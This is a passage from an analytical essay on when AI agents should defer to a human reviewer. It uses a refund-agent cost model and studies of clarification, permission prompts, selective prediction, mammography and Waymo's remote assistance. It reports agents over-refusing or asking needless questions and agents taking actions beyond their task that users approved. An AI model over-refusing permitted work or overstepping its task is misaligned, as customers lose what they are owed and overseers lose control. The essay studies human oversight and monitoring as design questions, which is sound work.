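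More searching did not help the models recognize what was missing either. When Thakur and colleagues let them request up to two more rounds of passages, the average rate at which they correctly declined to answer fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. An agent that keeps searching when it should ask may likewise find passages that resemble what it needs but don't contain the answer.

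### Why the results differ

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the test would not have detected it if training had also made Qwen3 32B ask needless questions about complete tasks. DeclineCraft includes 700 questions that a model should answer, which is why the loss showed up there. The models also differ greatly in size, with 32 billion parameters in Qwen3 32B and 3 billion in Trust-Align 3B. Finally, Trinh and colleagues tested their model on tasks built the same way as its training tasks, while the fine-tuned models in DeclineCraft were tested on a benchmark that others designed after those models were trained.

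What happens after the agent stops could explain part of the difference. A needless question wastes only a little time, because the agent gets the fact it asked for and continues, whereas a needless refusal loses the whole answer. If the refund agent asks the clerk about a clear request, the company loses 8. If it declines a genuine request and nobody takes over, the customer gets no refund, a loss of 40. Training that makes an agent somewhat too cautious would therefore do more harm when the agent can only refuse. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. A test would require training one model twice on the same mix of complete and incomplete tasks, once with replies and once without.

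Penalties for needless questions are another possible cause. Trinh and colleagues never trained a version without the 0.1 deduction, so their results don't show how much it contributed. *Why2Speak* provides better evidence, though from a different task. Its assistant interrupted far too often after training with a one-sided reward.

The simulated people in these studies make asking look better than it would be in a shop. The colleague in HiL-Bench has an answer for every gap and replies at once. The simulated users in LHAW and in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also know what the agent needs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) relaxes one of these assumptions. It trains some models with a patient user, who answers a fixed number of questions, and others with an impatient user, who may stop at any point. Its hypothesis is that the impatient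 user teaches a model to ask its most valuable questions first. But the models always ask in training, so they learn what to ask without learning to decide whether they should.

None of these experiments trained an agent with a person who gives wrong answers. The refund agent should stop asking a clerk if the clerk's misreadings make the answers worth less than the fee, but an agent trained only with a clerk who was always right would have had no reason to learn this.

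## When routing to a person beats updating the policy

The refund company can compare the cost of each option on the same batch of 1,000 requests. Suppose 100 are of the common, ambiguous kind and the agent decides the other 900 correctly. As before, asking the clerk costs 8, the clerk misreads 5% of ledger entries, and the monitor flags 90 of the ambiguous requests and 45 of the clear ones.

| Response | Cost per 1,000 requests | What the company pays for |
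|---|---|---|
| Leave the policy alone | 2,000 | 20 double payments |
| Retrain on reported double payments | 3,200 | 80 genuine customers refused |
| Monitor and clerk | 1,514 | 135 questions (1,080), misreadings (234), missed requests (200) |
| Agent asks about exactly the right 100 | 1,060 | 100 questions (800), misreadings (260) |
| Connect the agent to the ledger | 0 | A single outlay at the start, say 30,000 |

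The retraining figure assumes that the agent learns to refuse every request of the common kind. The monitor's figure assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes on the 45 clear requests. A 5% error rate on those requests would add about two wrong decisions and raise the monitor's figure by between 90 and 225. That figure also excludes the cost of the monitor. The monitor saves 486 per 1,000 requests, so one that cost 5,000 to build would recover that cost after about 10,300 requests.

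A modest rise in the fee eliminates the saving. At a fee of *f*, the monitor costs 135*f* + 434, which reaches 2,000 when *f* is about 11.6. Above that, it is cheaper for the company to let the agent pay everyone. An agent that asked only about ambiguous requests would avoid the third of the monitor's questions that concern clear ones, so it could keep asking until the fee reached 17.4.

The argument for routing cases to a person therefore needs five premises:

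1. The agent's inputs do not separate the cases that call for different actions.
2. The person has information or authority that the agent lacks.
3. The person answers well and in time.
4. The monitor finds enough of the cases.
5. The company has no cheaper way to give the agent the missing input.

### Whether the inputs separate the cases

If the inputs contain a clue to the right action, a policy can learn it, and the company doesn't have to pay a clerk for every request. Even a weak clue can be enough. The monitor's 1,514 works out to about 15 for each of the 100 ambiguous requests, so retraining beats the monitor if it cuts the average loss on these requests from 20 to below 15.

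The right repair depends on where the clue is. If it is in an earlier message, the agent needs a longer memory, or training to use the memory it has. If the clue is a code missing from the training data, such as "R7", the agent needs more data. Routing can still serve as a stopgap. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 requests carry the new code and each goes to the clerk. Routing them costs 800 per 1,000 requests, so retraining that cost 2,000 would pay for itself after 2,500 requests. In the meantime, the clerk's answers supply the missing examples.

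Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where a program did better than people because the inputs contained the information needed to decide. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before running many commands. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check that reads each proposed action blocked 89% of the same commands.

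Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake would not have damaged anything of theirs. But the gap is large, and the reason is plausible. The danger was visible in the text of the command, so a trained program could find it. A program that reads only the message and the order record could not do the same for counter refunds.

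### Whether the person knows more

A clerk who sees only the agent's screen would approve every payment. Sending that clerk the monitor's 135 requests would cost 3,080 per 1,000, because the company would pay for the questions and still make all 20 double payments. The company should instead leave the policy alone or send the clerk the ledger page with each request. If nobody has the missing fact, the company can only choose the action with the lowest average cost.

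People's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they can help. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which had to be labelled as containing an animal or not. Volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time. The researchers then gave 198 people recruited online 80 images that an AI system had deferred, chosen so that the system's own prediction was right for half of them. Without seeing that prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the system got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. They therefore did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing on the images where a referral is most useful.

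Authority is a separate reason for routing. A company may want a named person to answer for every payment above a limit, regardless of what that person knows, and comparing the harm from errors cannot settle whether it should. But the approval may not catch many errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance, including rules that made the agent ask before certain actions. The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. The approvals broke no rule, because an "ask" rule leaves the decision to the user.

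### How people respond when an AI system declines

Calculations of what routing saves usually assume that people decide referred cases as they would without an AI system. Two experiments contradict this assumption, in opposite directions.

Bondi and colleagues varied what people saw with each deferred image. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told that the AI system had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard image and concentrated more. Seeing the system's prediction made them less accurate. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw only that prediction were right 41.9% of the time, well below chance.

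*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome effect among 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination, each with its own treatment. They decided three cases alone and then six with a program that rated the likelihood of each cause. One group saw every rating. For the other group, the program withheld the wrong ratings and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These are the results for the conditions that the program mostly rated wrongly.

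| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong ratings shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong ratings withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong ratings. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such programs before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the other 181. The study was too small to test that difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise.

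The difference between the experiments may come from what people saw beside the message. In the Serengeti study, the system made one prediction per image, so hiding it left people with nothing else to rely on. The clinicians often saw ratings for the other possible causes next to the blank one, and those causes may have come to mind more easily.

A change in the kind of error matters when errors have different costs. Suppose the refund clerk reads a referral as a sign of fraud and wrongly refuses 11 more of every 100 genuine customers, the same increase as in the clinicians' missed treatments. Of the 90 ambiguous requests the clerk receives, 72 are genuine, so this adds about 317 to the bill. The monitor would then cost 1,831 per 1,000 requests and lose most of its advantage. In the referral, the agent should therefore leave out its own guess, state what it cannot see, and ask for that fact,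 as in "Does the ledger show a counter refund for this item?"

### Approval fatigue

A person who approves almost everything may stop checking what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most prompts were probably for safe commands, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness. The experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence, because testers refused about 17% of those commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

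The refund clerk is at risk too, because only 18 of the 135 referrals need a refusal. If the clerk refuses no genuine customer but catches only a share *c* of the double payments, the monitor costs

1,280 + 1,800 × (1 − *c*)

per 1,000 requests. This reaches 2,000 when *c* is 60%, so a clerk who catches fewer than 11 of the 18 is worse than no clerk. At the testers' 13.6%, the cost would be 2,835. Looking up a ledger entry is a simpler task than judging a computer command, so a clerk should do far better than that, provided the clerk opens the ledger.

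Poorly written prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

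*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an agent's user has to pursue a goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing consequences, and often cannot keep up. A refund clerk has a narrower job, and the company can make it harder to do carelessly. If the reply must include the ledger entry, or the date of the search that found none, the clerk cannot simply click "approve". The company can also copy Anthropic's experiment by mixing in a few test requests with known double payments. Each costs about 8 and shows whether the clerk is still checking the records.

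Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that people can handle routed cases well on a large scale. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

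| | Routed by AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that cancers between screenings would not rise by more than 20%. The ratio of the rates in the two groups was 0.88, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, the radiologists in the AI group had 44.2% less reading to do.

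A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further by having no radiologist read the images that the AI system rated as low risk. Two radiologists read each of the rest with the AI's support. All 31,301 women's examinations went through both this process and the standard one. The AI process cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit for an acceptable increase.

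Both trials combined routing with help in reading the images, so they do not show how much routing contributed. The radiologists also had no hidden fact comparable to the ledger. But the trials show that trained readers can stay accurate when a program chooses how much attention they give each case. The radiologists were doing their ordinary work, whereas Claude Code's prompts interrupt people doing something else.

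Even a prompt answer to a clear question can be wrong. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes a driverless Waymo taxi that stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car asked a remote employee in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, but it might have asked again if it had treated the reply as evidence to weigh against what its own cameras showed.

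### When every agent asks at once

An accurate answer that arrives late may be worth less than a guess. In the simplest model of a queue, questions arrive at random and one clerk answers them. The average time from question to answer is then the average handling time divided by the share of the day the clerk is free. If a question takes four minutes to handle on average, the average wait for an answer is eight minutes when the clerk is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 90% and 80 minutes at 95%. If questions arrive faster than the clerk can answer them, the queue grows until the questions slow down.

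During the power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis asked for confirmation before they crossed at dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works if the cars need help at different times.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at dark junctions, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo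 notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service. An immobile car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city cautions that it does not keep its records for this purpose and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power failure. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologized at a later hearing and said that the surge in requests had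 also delayed answers on the hotline.

Average demand for remote assistants is a poor guide to how many a fleet needs when hundreds of cars meet the same difficulty within an hour. Outsiders cannot easily estimate that number either. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-car companies answered a senator's questions, but none disclosed how often remote staff step in.

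When no answer comes in time, the refund agent can pay the refund. A car in the middle of a junction has no such easy default, because waiting blocks the road and proceeding may be dangerous. Its developers have to work in advance to reduce how often it needs to ask for help.

### How many cases the monitor must find

Each ambiguous request that the monitor sends to the clerk saves 20 − 10.6 = 9.4, and each clear request it sends (a false alarm) wastes 8. With 45 false alarms, the monitor must find at least 39 of the 100 ambiguous requests to produce a net saving. If it finds 90, it still produces a net saving with up to 105 false alarms, or just under 12% of the clear requests.

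The monitor is also worth using only if enough requests are ambiguous. If only 20 in 1,000 were, the same monitor would cost 623 per 1,000 requests, compared with 400 for leaving the policy alone. The costs are equal when about 4.5% of requests are ambiguous. Below that share, the company should accept the occasional double payment unless it can make the monitor more selective.

If the monitor misses too many cases, the company can often replace it with a written rule. Telling the agent to ask the clerk about every request of the common kind, which it can recognize, may work as well as a trained monitor. If the ambiguous kind is harder to describe, the company can train the agent to ask. At best, that would cost 1,060 per 1,000 requests, but a trained agent that missed ten ambiguous requests and asked about 45 clear ones would cost the same as the monitor.

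The missed cases are hard to count. The 865 requests that the monitor leaves to the agent include about two double payments. Auditors would have to check about 1,300 such requests at random to have a 95% chance of finding one double payment. They will learn more from the same effort if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the monitor's threshold, as long as they also check some of the others.

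### Giving the agent the missing input

Routing is a recurring expense, while a new input is mostly a one-time expense. Connecting the agent to the ledger costs 30,000. It becomes cheaper than leaving the policy alone after 15,000 requests, and cheaper than using the monitor and clerk after about 19,800, or roughly 20 weeks at 1,000 requests a week. Money the company has already spent on a monitor does not change the comparison.

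This assumes that the ledger is complete and that the agent reads it without error. If shops record only half their counter refunds in it, the connected agent still costs 1,000 per 1,000 requests. The connection would then need about 58,400 requests to become cheaper than a clerk who has a complete record. Handwritten ledgers and privacy rules can also rule out a connection at any reasonable price, and routing then remains the better response.

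A cheaper, less complete input may be enough. Suppose the agent asks each customer with an ambiguous request whether they have been to a shop about the item, pays those who say no and refuses those who say yes. If the question were free, this would cost 1,120 per 1,000 requests, less than the monitor and clerk. It would stay cheaper as long as each question cost less than about 3.9. But the agent would refuse eight genuine customers in every 1,000 requests, and the saving depends on honest answers. If customers who had already been paid learned to say no, the cost would rise to 2,320, more than the cost of not asking.

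Part of Waymo's response to the power failure was to start telling its cars about regional outages. Waymo told the regulator that by January 2026 it had also added an internal alert for sudden surges in confirmation requests at dark signals. A blackout affects hundreds of cars, so telling all of them once takes much less work than answering each car at each junction. Because the ledger contains a different fact for every customer, the agent needs access to all of it.

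### A procedure for a repeated failure

A team whose agent keeps getting one kind of case wrong can work through these steps in order.

1. Draw a random sample of cases, including those where the agent refused or did nothing, and find out what the right action was. Put a price on each kind of error. The complaints that reached the team are not a random sample.
2. Look for near-identical inputs that called for different actions, first in single observations and then in whole histories. If the history separates the cases, fix the agent's memory. If the input was unfamiliar or the training data never separated two goals, collect the right examples and retrain.
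3. Write down the missing fact in one sentence and find out who or what has it. If nobody does, choose the action with the lowest average cost and leave the policy alone.
4. Get a price for giving the agent that fact, or part of it, and divide it by the expected saving per case. If the connection is worth building but will take months, route cases to a person until it is ready.
5. Test the people before relying on them. Give them past cases with known answers, in the form and at the pace they will meet at work, and record both their errors and their response times.
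6. Choose the monitor's threshold by total cost, including false alarms. Place the check before the first step that cannot be undone, and set a time limit, a default action and an alert for surges.
7. Keep measuring the fee, the person's error rate and the share of ambiguous cases. For the refund company, a fee above 11.6 or a share below 4.5% means that the monitor should be switched off or made more selective.
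8. Reuse the person's answers for training only in a form that keeps the missing fact in the agent's input.

The last step needs care because the clerk's decisions can be misleading as training data. If the company pairs each original message with the clerk's final decision, the agent again copies a teacher who has more information than it does, which costs 2,240 per 1,000 requests. Training only on the payments that the clerk overruled costs 3,200, like training on reported errors.

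The company should instead split each useful referral into two examples. In the first, the input is the message and the order record, and the right action is to ask the clerk. The second adds the clerk's reply to the input, and the right action is to pay or refuse based on that reply. The agent can learn both without averaging over hidden situations, because each input is enough to determine the right action. The training data should also include the 45 false alarms, as examples of requests the agent should decide without asking. It also needs a random sample of ordinary requests, or the agent may learn to ask about everything.

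Only an answer that holds for every customer, such as whether the company refunds opened items, can go straight into the policy.

The company should also check the answers before it trains on them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. Even when the refund clerk makes no mistakes, he or she approves 117 of 135 referrals, so an agent trained to predict approval would hardly ever ask. Replies that cite a ledger entry or a completed search are safer to train on, and auditors can check a sample of them against the ledger.

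Before releasing the retrained agent, the team should run it on a fresh random sample and add up the total cost of double payments, wrongful refusals and questions. The monitor should stay on during this test and be recalibrated afterward, because the retrained agent makes different mistakes from those its threshold was set to catch.
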